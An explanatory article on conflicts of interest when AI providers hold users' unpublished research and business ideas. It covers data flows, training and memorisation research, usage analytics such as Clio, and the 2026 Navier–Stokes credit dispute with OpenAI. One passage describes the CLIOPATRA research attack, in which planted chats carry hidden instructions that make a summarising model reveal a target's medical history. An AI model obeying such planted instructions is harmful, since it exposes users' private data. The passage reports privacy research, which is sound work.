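# Conflicts of interest when AI providers see their users' unfinished innovations

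## What does an AI provider see, and why is that a conflict of interest?

An AI provider is a company that develops AI models and sells access to them, either directly or through other firms' products. The largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Researchers, programmers and businesses use these assistants to check proofs, repair code, draft grant applications and work out plans. Much of this work is unfinished innovation, meaning a proof, design, program or plan that its author has not published, patented or brought to market. Users have to share this work to get help with it, so the provider receives it early, sometimes before the author's colleagues do. AI providers also do research and launch products, some in their customers' fields.

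A mathematician with half of a proof might talk through the missing step with a chatbot. A software firm might give a coding agent (a program that reads, edits and runs code over many steps) access to code that nobody outside the firm has seen. A founder with no product yet might ask an assistant to find flaws in a business plan.

### Supplier and possible competitor

AI providers compete hard to supply researchers with their models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offered 100,000 academics free use of the company's best models. In November, *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the number to 200,000. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* makes a similar offer to 10,000 people.

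AI providers compete with their users most plainly in biology and software. Anthropic runs a biology research lab, and in September 2026 it announced that AI agents working for the lab had found an odd DNA pattern in viral genomes (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). A biologist who pays for Claude is buying from a company with its own biology lab. In software, *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a Brookings commentary, reports that Cursor, a coding app that runs largely on Anthropic's models, was one of Anthropic's best customers, and that Anthropic's own tool Claude Code now competes with it directly. In mathematics, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. 张 (2026), in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, describes the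 dispute that followed with a mathematician who had used OpenAI's tools.

Users often cannot find out whether the provider competes with them. The mathematician does not know if a team inside the company is working on her problem, or will be next month. In its July announcement, OpenAI wrote that it wants researchers to pursue their own questions with its tools, and that it does not plan to pick the problems for them. It also said it does not plan to "try to solve them all ourselves", which leaves open the possibility that it will try to solve some.

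A conflict of interest exists when someone who serves another person also has an interest of their own that could work against that service. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as that company's case reaches the court, however honest the judge is. An AI provider is in the same position once it holds a user's unfinished work and would gain by reaching the same result or market first. The conflict exists even if the provider behaves well, so identifying it does not accuse the provider of misconduct. Two researchers raised complaints in September 2026, one against OpenAI and one against Anthropic, but neither claimed to have proof that a company had used their work, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a news report by Tom Howarth in *Science*.

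Brookings uses the phrase "inherent conflict of interest" for a company that sells its customers a key input and uses the same input to compete with them. Brookings worries that the provider might cut off a rival or give it worse service, though it points out that a firm that loses access to one model can move to another. With unfinished work, the concern is that customers reveal their ideas to the provider. This problem is harder to escape because changing providers does not undo the disclosure.

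### What reaches the provider

Most obviously, the provider sees the inputs a user sends to the model and the outputs the model returns. Outputs deserve as much attention as inputs. If the assistant repairs the mathematician's argument, the output contains the repaired version, which is worth more than her draft.

A service also keeps a stored history of past conversations so that the user can reopen them. For research, this history can be the most revealing part because it preserves the order of events. Someone reading the mathematician's history would learn which methods she tried, where each one failed, and in which week she went from asking whether something worked to asking how to write it up.

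AI providers can see much more than what users type, because users also give them access to files. The tools in OpenAI's academic programme can connect to Google Drive, Gmail, Slack and GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. A coding agent can disclose even more. To change one function, it may read the surrounding files, the tests and the notes that programmers left for each other. When the model runs on the provider's machines, whatever the agent passes to the model goes there too, so a software firm that asks about one bug may send the provider a good part of its product.

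A firm's instructions to a coding agent also record, in plain language, its choices about what to build next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to the model.

Finally, the provider holds usage records: who used the service, when, how heavily and for what kind of task. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and outside economists, notes that the leading AI companies "hold real-time telemetry on how researchers actually use models", whereas papers, citations and patents appear with a delay. The study started with about 15 million anonymised Gemini interactions, then used one classifier to discard non-work and educational use, a filter to keep the occupations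 in which research is concentrated, and a second classifier to pick out the science. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) did comparable work on 207,000 research sessions. Both studies show that a provider can separate research from everything else people type, automatically and in bulk, although they were economic studies and nothing suggests that either company used them to choose research targets.

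A provider can "see" a message without anyone reading it. Its computers process every message and may store a copy and sort it by topic, and an employee may or may not read it. For a November 2026 study of scientists' use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers looked only at labels assigned by an automatic classifier and did not read the messages, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). That protects the scientists' privacy quite well but their competitive position less well, since a list of topics can be useful to a rival even without the messages.

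### Answering, training and the kind of account

When the mathematician asks about a lemma, the provider runs her text through a model made of billions of numbers that earlier training has fixed. Answering her does not change those numbers, so the model will not pass her lemma to the next user. But the provider may keep a copy of the conversation.

Training is a separate, later step. The provider collects examples and adjusts the model's numbers so that its outputs come closer to the ones the provider wants. If the mathematician's session is among the examples, some of her reasoning may end up in a model that everyone uses, including the provider's own researchers. In *Black Box Absorption*, Cao (2025) describes the stages that can come between a user's session and the updated model: logging, selection of some conversations for human review, assembly of a dataset, and retraining. Cao, an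 independent researcher, pieced this sequence together from companies' public documents, so it shows what could happen to an idea but doesn't document any particular case.

Whether a provider may train on a user's inputs depends largely on the type of account. With a consumer account, which an individual opens, the provider may train on inputs unless the user opts out. With a business account, which covers company subscriptions and access through an API (the connection by which other software calls the model), the provider does not train on inputs by default. A paid account can still be a consumer account. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Free, Go, Plus and Pro together as individual plans, so the mathematician has a consumer account even if she pays for Pro herself. The software firm probably has a business account, but if an employee pastes a file into a personal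 chatbot at home, the consumer rules apply to that file. The founder has no company yet and is probably on a free plan.

The name of a plan doesn't always show whether the provider trains on users' data. OpenAI's academic programme began in July with workspaces that had "business-grade privacy and security protections", while the November round gives participants ChatGPT Plus, an individual plan. OpenAI says that in both rounds it does not train on what participants share by default.

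Research POP notes that a promise not to train on user material does not necessarily rule out other processing, and that agreements may deal separately with retention, human review, aggregated information and the analysis of de-identified data. De-identified data is user material without names and other identifying details, so it could still include the mathematician's proof.

### Why unfinished work is more exposed

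The three users stand to lose different things. In mathematics, most of the credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first. If someone else publishes first, the mathematician may be left with a second proof of a known result and little to show for a year or more of work. The software firm keeps its code and customers but loses its head start, since a larger company may offer the same feature to far more people before the firm has finished testing. The founder has neither code nor customers. Business ideas are common, and carrying them out is often the hard part, but a good plan also contains evidence that was hard to get, such as which customers agreed to pay and at what price. A competitor could use that evidence at once.

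If their work were finished, all three would have public evidence of it. A paper has a publication date, a patent has a filing date, and a product on sale has buyers and a lead in the market. If a similar result appears later, outsiders can compare the two. For unfinished work, the best evidence of who had which idea, and when, may be the chat history, which is stored on the provider's servers. Users can keep their own dated records, an option Research POP mentions, but these show only that the user had the idea, not what the provider did with it.

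A resemblance between a provider's result and a user's unfinished work also does little to prove that the provider used that work. 张 reports the view of Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, that AI agents could keep beating scientists to results by drawing on humanity's accumulated knowledge, without using private data. If Irving is right, coincidental resemblances will become common. Outsiders will be unable to tell from the resemblance alone whether a provider used private work, which harms both users with genuine grievances and honest providers.

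A very small piece of unfinished work can also give away its value. Suppose that a problem has ten plausible lines of attack, that each takes a month to test, and that exactly one works. A team that tries them in random order needs five and a half months on average. If the team already knows which one works, it needs only one month, and it doesn't have to copy any part of another team's proof. A list of the nine that fail would save it the same amount of time. A company that can run ten AI agents at once would save less time, but it would still save nine-tenths of the computing.

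Cao calls the thing at risk an "idea unit", the smallest piece of a new idea that someone could act on. An idea unit is defined by the effect it makes possible, so rewording does not remove it. This limits how well users can protect their ideas themselves. 张 reports that Sandra Laurentino, a reproductive epigeneticist in Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors and first replaces the names of variables and parameters with generic labels. That hides what the experiment is about, but it would protect the software firm less, because the firm's secret is how the code works.

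The hint could also come from many people. Howarth's report, as summarised by Research POP, raises the possibility that analysing conversations together could show which problems are attracting attention, where researchers are stuck and which approaches look close to a breakthrough. Individuals are usually harder to pick out among many users, but in a speciality with a dozen active people, a few who keep returning to one odd problem stand out. Howarth presents combined analysis as a possible source of hints, not as an explanation of either of the disputed discoveries.

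### How much research passes through assistants

The most widely quoted count comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026). Roughly 1.3 million users were sending ChatGPT nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, up from 5.7 million messages a week at the start of 2025. A message counted as advanced if it was research-oriented and needed graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer competently. OpenAI repeated the 1.3 million and 8.4 million figures in July 2026. Use was growing fast, so the true number is probably higher now.

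That count doesn't show how much of this is unfinished innovation, because it includes questions about published papers and routine calculations, and it covers only one company's chatbot. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), the OpenAI study that relied on classifier labels, gives a better indication. It covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, or around 300 each. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. According to 智东西, scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had in 36% of the messages about research ideas, brought a specific question in 35%, and asked it to propose an idea in 23%. So the scientist supplied the starting point in about seven out of ten of these messages. These scientists had signed up for a free AI programme and are presumably keener than most, but heavy use is not confined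 to them. Nearly half of the more than 600 scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use some form of AI every day.

The provider also receives the most traffic in fields where its own interest is most certain. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported that, among the research fields in OpenAI's January data, computer science, data science and AI had the most advanced use of ChatGPT. The provider already competes with users who work on AI.

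Users sometimes send a provider work that belongs to someone else. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts, and many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. Grant applications are exposed in the same way when outside reviewers upload them for a quick evaluation, which the Wellcome Trust and other funders have banned. The mathematician could avoid chatbots and still have her proof reach a provider if a referee uploaded it to save time.

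## How could a user's idea reach the provider's own work?

A hypothetical chemist has found that adding a little of a cheap salt to a battery's electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes, doubles the battery's life. She has neither published nor patented the finding. For four months she has used an AI assistant on a consumer account to interpret her test data, work out why eleven other salts failed and, lately, draft a patent application. The assistant's provider has a materials research team, or might start one.

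Her idea could get from her account to that team in five ways. The last column of the table gives a denial the provider could truthfully make in each case.

| Route | What the provider must store | Who must act | Time needed | Trace left | True denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An employee reads the session | The conversation, in readable form | A reviewer, engineer or support worker | Minutes | An access log, if the provider keeps one | "We did not train on your data" |
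| An internal tool retrieves it | The conversation or a summary, in a searchable store | An employee who asks the tool a question | Seconds or minutes | A query log | "No employee opened your chat" |
| Usage analysis points to her field | Only summaries and counts | An analyst or product manager | Days to months | A report with no link to her | "Nobody read your conversation" |
| The session enters training | A training set, or a score computed from her reactions | Engineers who have never heard of her | Hours to months | A data file, perhaps deleted, and tiny changes across the model | "No one looked at your data" |
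| The provider hears that a solution exists | Nothing | A manager who assigns people and computers | Days, plus any laboratory work | Perhaps an internal message | "We never had access to your work" |

### A person or an internal tool finds the session

Employees may read a user's conversation for routine reasons. A support worker may look at a chat after the user reports a fault, or a reviewer may check whether a safety filter was right to flag a question about reactive chemicals. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), which describes a study of six US companies' privacy policies, reports that some of the companies also let people review transcripts for model training. Cao suggests that novel and complex prompts could be attractive candidates for this review because they help train better models. If so, a person is more likely to read the chemist's sessions than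 a request for a dinner recipe.

Someone at the provider who reads a user's chat can remember a detail, such as the name of a salt, and mention it to a colleague over lunch without copying anything. The access log will show only that an authorised person opened the chat. Providers can make this less likely by letting fewer people read chats. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees who study general usage cannot see raw conversations, but a separate version of Clio, built for safety work, produces results that a small number of authorised staff can link to individual accounts.

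An internal search tool could find the salt even if nobody set out to read her chats. OpenAI has built its staff an agent that answers plain-English questions by reasoning over the company's data platform. VentureBeat reported that the platform holds more than 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets, and that over 4,000 of about 5,000 employees use the data team's tools. The agent's users include research and product teams, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI streamlines data analysis with in-house AI agent*.

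Such an agent could retrieve a customer's chat only if the company had put chats, or summaries of them, where the agent may search. The fact that OpenAI has an agent is not evidence that it has done this. But these tools make mistakes in access permissions more serious. Researchers used to have to know which of 70,000 datasets to open. With an agent, a general question about electrolytes might bring back the salt from anywhere the permissions allow, and the researcher might never learn that it came from a customer.

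### Usage analysis shows where the activity is

Providers also make derived data from conversations, meaning summaries, categories, statistics or test questions. The best-documented system for this is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done, under instructions to leave out private details.
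2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that places similar answers close together, and then groups neighbours into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, and a third removes descriptions that still contain private information.
5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by size or by growth rate.

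In a test on almost 20,000 artificial chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories 94% of the time. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost less than $500.

Her salt alone would probably not appear on this map, because the system aims to exclude clusters with fewer than 1,000 users, according to Willison's blog post *Clio*. Her field might well appear, though. Tamkin and colleagues found thousands of low-level clusters, including one on cancer immunology research and treatments, and a cluster on electrolyte additives would be only a little narrower. A product manager who saw that cluster double in a quarter would have a good reason to hire battery chemists or build a tool for them.

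Analysts can also choose what to ask about users' conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote their own questions, on topics such as how users felt and what roles they kept for themselves. Claude then answered the questions for roughly 250,000 conversations per group. Analysts could just as easily ask which approach the user reported as working. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and both the pilot and the original Clio study left out business customers.

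Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the harms the company guards against when it shares such results, including linking a recognisable company to its unannounced product plans. The list reasonably excludes general patterns among anonymous users, because the research would be useless without them. The document does not cover Anthropic's internal use of the tool. It therefore offers little protection to the chemist, whose risk is that the provider itself will notice a general pattern.

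Researchers disagree about how well Clio protects individuals from outsiders. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the pilot's results and could not identify any user, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system by planting chats designed to land in the same cluster as a target's. These chats contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the target's details. Starting from only an age, a gender and one symptom, the researchers recovered the medical history in up to 65% of artificial medical chats, with almost no false results. Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because attackers would not know when a study was sampling. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside research partners, or people close to them, might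 know. This dispute is secondary for the chemist because the provider, unlike a rival laboratory, already has her conversations, and only its own rules decide who may ask what about them.

Derived data can shape training too. In an interview that Willison quotes, Anthropic staff explained how they stop Claude from refusing harmless requests. They look at the topics of conversations, then hire people to write training examples on those topics and generate more by machine, without using the conversations themselves. A provider that noticed weak answers about electrolytes could do the same with hired chemists, and its next model would be better at her subject without being trained on anything she wrote.

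### Why removing names does not remove ideas

Suppose the chemist types, "At our lab in Ulm, Jana and I found that 2% of this salt doubles cycle life." After de-identification, the sentence might read, "A research group found that 2% of this salt doubles cycle life." Everything a competitor would want is still there. If the aim is to train a model on chemistry, the provider has to keep these details, because the model couldn't learn chemistry from a session with the chemistry removed.

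De-identification protects people, and companies describe it that way. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises steps to reduce the personal information in training datasets. Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. A salt and a dose identify nobody, except perhaps in a very small field, so de-identification could leave them in the data.

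Removing the chemist's name also has a disadvantage for her. Once the provider has cut the link between her account and her text, it will struggle to tell her whether her text went into a training set. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement about Tristan Buckmaster, the mathematician in the Navier–Stokes dispute. In it, OpenAI denies that anyone accessed specific user data and admits that de-identified data may have helped improve its models, two claims that can both be true.

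### What a model keeps from a rare text

All six companies in the study that Stanford HAI describes train on consumer chats by default. Under OpenAI's policy, even a user who has opted out may send an entire conversation to training by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. If the chemist kept four months of work in one thread, a single click could make all of it available for training.

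Whether a later model would know about the salt depends heavily on how often the information is repeated in its training text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition in *Hubble* by training pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion adjustable numbers on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained one model in each pair on ordinary text and the other on the same text plus book passages, biographies and test questions. Each of these items was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the count chosen at random. Any difference between the two models must therefore come from the insertions.

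Models usually retained little from a text that appeared only once in training. After 16 appearances, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could supply a missing detail from a biography almost every time, provided that the prompt contained the rest. Larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions, while a larger corpus weakened the effect. Smaller models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and retained those from the last quarter best. The chemist's idea is therefore at greater risk if the provider uses her chats for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that comes after the main one.

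Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied that later round. They fine-tuned four small models on data containing email addresses and phone numbers, then gave each model the text that had preceded an address or number and checked whether it produced the rest. In one test they used the same 50 items at different levels of repetition in Google's Gemma-2-2B:

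| Times in the training data | Share of items recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

Other models were more resistant. Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none of the email addresses at 10 repetitions and 62% at 50. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and an email address is a fixed string, unlike an idea.

Over four months, the chemist's chats may include twenty slightly different versions of her patent draft. The small differences do little to prevent a model from memorising it. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier work by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, who found that near-copies add about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, the number of duplicates was the best single predictor of what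 one small model would memorise.

Models rarely reproduce even memorised text in normal use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three models whose complete training text they could search. When they prompted with ordinary sentences, the longest passage that an answer shared with the training text averaged 13 to 18 tokens, and at most 3 answers in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. With no prompt, the models often copied more, but mostly software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. The striking cases of copying also involve famous texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes recovering two whole novels, *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Unlike the chemist's notes, which are not on the web, those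 books are widely quoted there.

So a stranger is unlikely to see her patent draft on the screen, but a competitor could use the idea without her wording. The evidence on whether a model could pass on the idea is thinner and more mixed. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings was better at answering from a person's name alone, which suggests that varied phrasing helps a model store the fact and not just the sentence. The chemist has likewise been rephrasing her finding since the spring. But models trained on reworded exam questions still failed the original questions. None of these experiments ran the most useful test, which would be to plant an unpublished scientific idea and check whether the model proposed it to somebody else.

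A very small change in a model's answers could be enough. Suppose the model names her salt once in 10,000 answers when asked for promising additives, and training on her sessions raises this to once in 1,000. No individual user would notice, but if the provider's materials team runs 1,000 agents on the problem, the chance that at least one of them proposes the salt rises from about 10% to about 63%. Somebody would still have to test it.

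Providers can reduce the effect by changing how they train their models. When Noor and colleagues limited how much each example could change the model and added random noise during training, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts. But the models also performed worse, with Gemma-2-2B's score on a test of logical inference falling from about 86% to 74%.

### Learning from what users accept

A provider can sometimes train a model on users' reactions within hours, instead of collecting texts and waiting months for the next model. The coding app Cursor does this with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor uses reinforcement learning, in which software scores each of the model's actions and adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely.

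In their simplified example, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion with probability *p* of being accepted therefore has an expected score of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the model learns to show suggestions only when they have at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

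Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they turned billions of tokens of user interactions into scores and released a new version as often as every five hours. The measured gains were modest. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The researchers are also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations.

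For unfinished work, a user's reaction may be more informative than the text. Suppose the assistant suggested twelve salts to the chemist, and she asked excited follow-up questions about only one. A system that rewarded suggestions with good follow-ups would favour that salt the next time somebody described a similar problem. The outcome of four months of laboratory work would have shaped the system without a person reading anything. Jackson and colleagues note that the signal is noisy and needs large batches, so one chemist's reactions would barely affect a single update. Reactions from a few hundred chemists working on similar cells would have a larger effect.

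Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, contrast today's separate training runs, for which a provider has to keep a lot of user data, with continual learning, in which a model could update directly from passing interactions. If continual learning becomes practical, zero data retention, under which the provider stores no inputs or outputs after answering, would not by itself prevent learning from them. Dinneen and Vagle also note that the knowledge needed to compete in a new market may be tacit, in which case no one could piece it together from what customers type.

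### Why influence is so hard to prove

A year later the provider announces a battery additive that resembles the chemist's, and she wants to know whether the provider's model was trained on her sessions. Researchers have developed membership tests for such questions. The tests rely on a model's tendency to predict text from its training data more confidently than similar text outside that data. Researchers score each test by the chance that it ranks a training text above one the model wasn't trained on, so a coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

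Four common tests for whether a text was in the training data scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on the largest Hubble model when the text had appeared once, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. They were nearly perfect for texts that had appeared 64 times. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tried one of the strongest known methods, which requires training many comparison models. It beat chance but scored below 0.7 in practical settings.

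Rewording also makes detection harder. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly altered training text may keep its sensitive information but no longer match the original. The chemist would be testing her own sentences, but the provider might have trained on a cleaned or summarised version. Many tests also need the probability the model assigns to each token, which an ordinary chatbot user does not see.

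A positive result would not settle the matter either, because her sessions might have been in the training data without influencing the additive. Noor and colleagues found that a test that was excellent at spotting training examples in some models, scoring above 0.96, did little better than chance (0.54) at predicting which examples a model would reproduce.

The decisive experiment would be to retrain the model without her sessions and see whether it still proposes the salt. Only the provider could do this, and it would take an enormous amount of computing. The Hubble project used 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and its largest model had 8 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 500 billion tokens of text. Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many. One rerun might not be enough, because chance differences between training runs also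 affect what a model reproduces. Noor and colleagues saw the first successful extraction at different levels of repetition in otherwise identical runs.

An easier approach is to make the existing model forget her sessions and compare the two versions. Wei and colleagues tried three such "unlearning" methods, and all three also damaged the model's knowledge of similar texts that it was supposed to keep. If a treated model stopped proposing the salt, nobody could tell whether it had lost her sessions or some of its general knowledge of electrolytes. Searching the training files for her text would be far simpler. Barmina and colleagues used this kind of search, but they had to choose models with public training data, and commercial providers rarely publish theirs.

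### Hearing that a solution exists

The last route doesn't require any of her data. OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes effort, as Willison quotes it, begins with a rumour on September 1, 2026 that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions worth a million dollars each. The company set its agents to work on all the open problems, and they resolved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started. Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

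A rumour that someone has solved a problem is valuable because it makes success seem more likely. Few managers would spend $15 million on a problem that had gone unsolved for decades, but many more would if they believed someone had just solved it with similar tools. Willison describes the same effect in computer security. He cites Anil Madhavapeddy's remark that the rumour of a bug is now enough to find it, since anyone who hears of an unpatched flaw can send agents to look.

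The chemist is better protected than a mathematician. A computer can check a proof in hours, but a materials team has to build cells and charge them repeatedly, which can take months. Knowing only that somebody has a good additive would leave the team with thousands of candidates, though knowing that it's a cheap salt would leave far fewer. She may have let that detail slip at a conference, in which case opting out of training or deleting her account would make no difference.

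## What happened in the 2026 disputes between mathematicians and OpenAI?

In September 2026 two mathematicians said publicly that OpenAI had announced results close to unpublished work they had been developing with its products. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University studies the equations of fluid flow, and Andreas Thom of TU Dresden studies groups, a basic structure in algebra. OpenAI admits that a rumour about Buckmaster's work prompted it to attempt the same problem. Nobody has shown that the company used either man's data, though its denials do not cover some months.

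### A year of work before the rumour

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Mathematicians often study it alongside the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction).

In the forced version of either problem, an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller, acts on the fluid, and the mathematician may choose that force. In the unforced version, no outside force acts on the fluid after the start, so a blow-up is harder to produce. The official Millennium problem accepts a forced blow-up as a solution if the force is smooth.

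The method at the centre of the dispute was public. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite series of solutions, each well behaved, into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force on the fluid was too rough to satisfy the Millennium Prize rules. Most of the field was using computer-assisted methods, so few people were trying to make the force smooth.

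Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but Buckmaster says the collaboration was personal and involved no agreement with either man's employer. Buckmaster paid for his group's AI tools from his own research funds, including a large bill from OpenAI.

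Progress was slow for most of the year. They first got a blow-up with a smooth push for a simpler equation, which describes flow through a porous material. On August 15 they got one for Euler, and on August 22 they verified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. Buckmaster found the machine-written proof horrendous to read. He and Alpöge wanted to spend weeks turning it into a proper paper, and in the meantime their checked result was unpublished.

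### The rumour and the 88 hours

OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28. On September 1, it launched agents after a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. This is the fifth route described in the previous section. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the motive on X, saying he had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

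OpenAI's September 8 post, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, gives the order of events. The company gave separate groups of agents the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which require a proof that fluids stay smooth and two a proof that a forced fluid can blow up. Other agents worked on easier problems, and nearly 100 of them found an unforced blow-up for the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. On September 5, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a forced Navier–Stokes fluid can blow up. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

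A rumour about two unnamed Millennium problems gave OpenAI little idea where to look, but the company learned more during the week. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who later negotiated with the pair, says Alpöge contacted one of the company's employees that Wednesday, September 2. On Thursday Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he might be the person behind the rumour and that he and Alpöge would shortly post work in the area. He didn't name a theorem, but he is known for his work on fluids.

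If the Euler agents started with the others, their 50 hours ended that Thursday or early on Friday. So OpenAI narrowed its effort to Navier–Stokes at about the time it had reason to connect the rumour with fluids. The company says it did so because of the Euler result, which is reason enough. But by Sunday it also believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and it doesn't say in its post when it started to believe this. If it was before the switch, knowing the two men's names may have helped OpenAI choose the problem, and it could have got that help without opening anybody's chats.

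### The calls of September 6

OpenAI's post says that the company contacted the pair after it finished checking its proof on September 6. By Buckmaster's account, the two sides were in touch before OpenAI had a proof. The mathematician he had emailed on Thursday replied the same day, offered computing power and asked for details "to avoid competing here". On Friday OpenAI asked him to meet that day, and he put it off until the following week. On Sunday OpenAI asked again, and Buckmaster spoke twice with Bubeck and the mathematician, without Alpöge. Buckmaster became suspicious when he learned that OpenAI had a *forced* blow-up, the kind that he and Alpöge had quietly been pursuing. He asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer, according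 to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

The conversation then turned to credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI made two offers. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found it. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. When Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as it proposed, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career.

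In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off his own work. By his account, they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he remarked that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to do that with an Anthropic employee involved. He apologised for the career remark, which he says he retracted immediately, and said that Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Altman said that everyone on his team had acted with integrity.

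The two accounts of authorship are partly compatible, since Buckmaster's second offer also concerned a paper about OpenAI's proof. They differ more on what was said and the tone, and no recording or independent inquiry has settled those differences.

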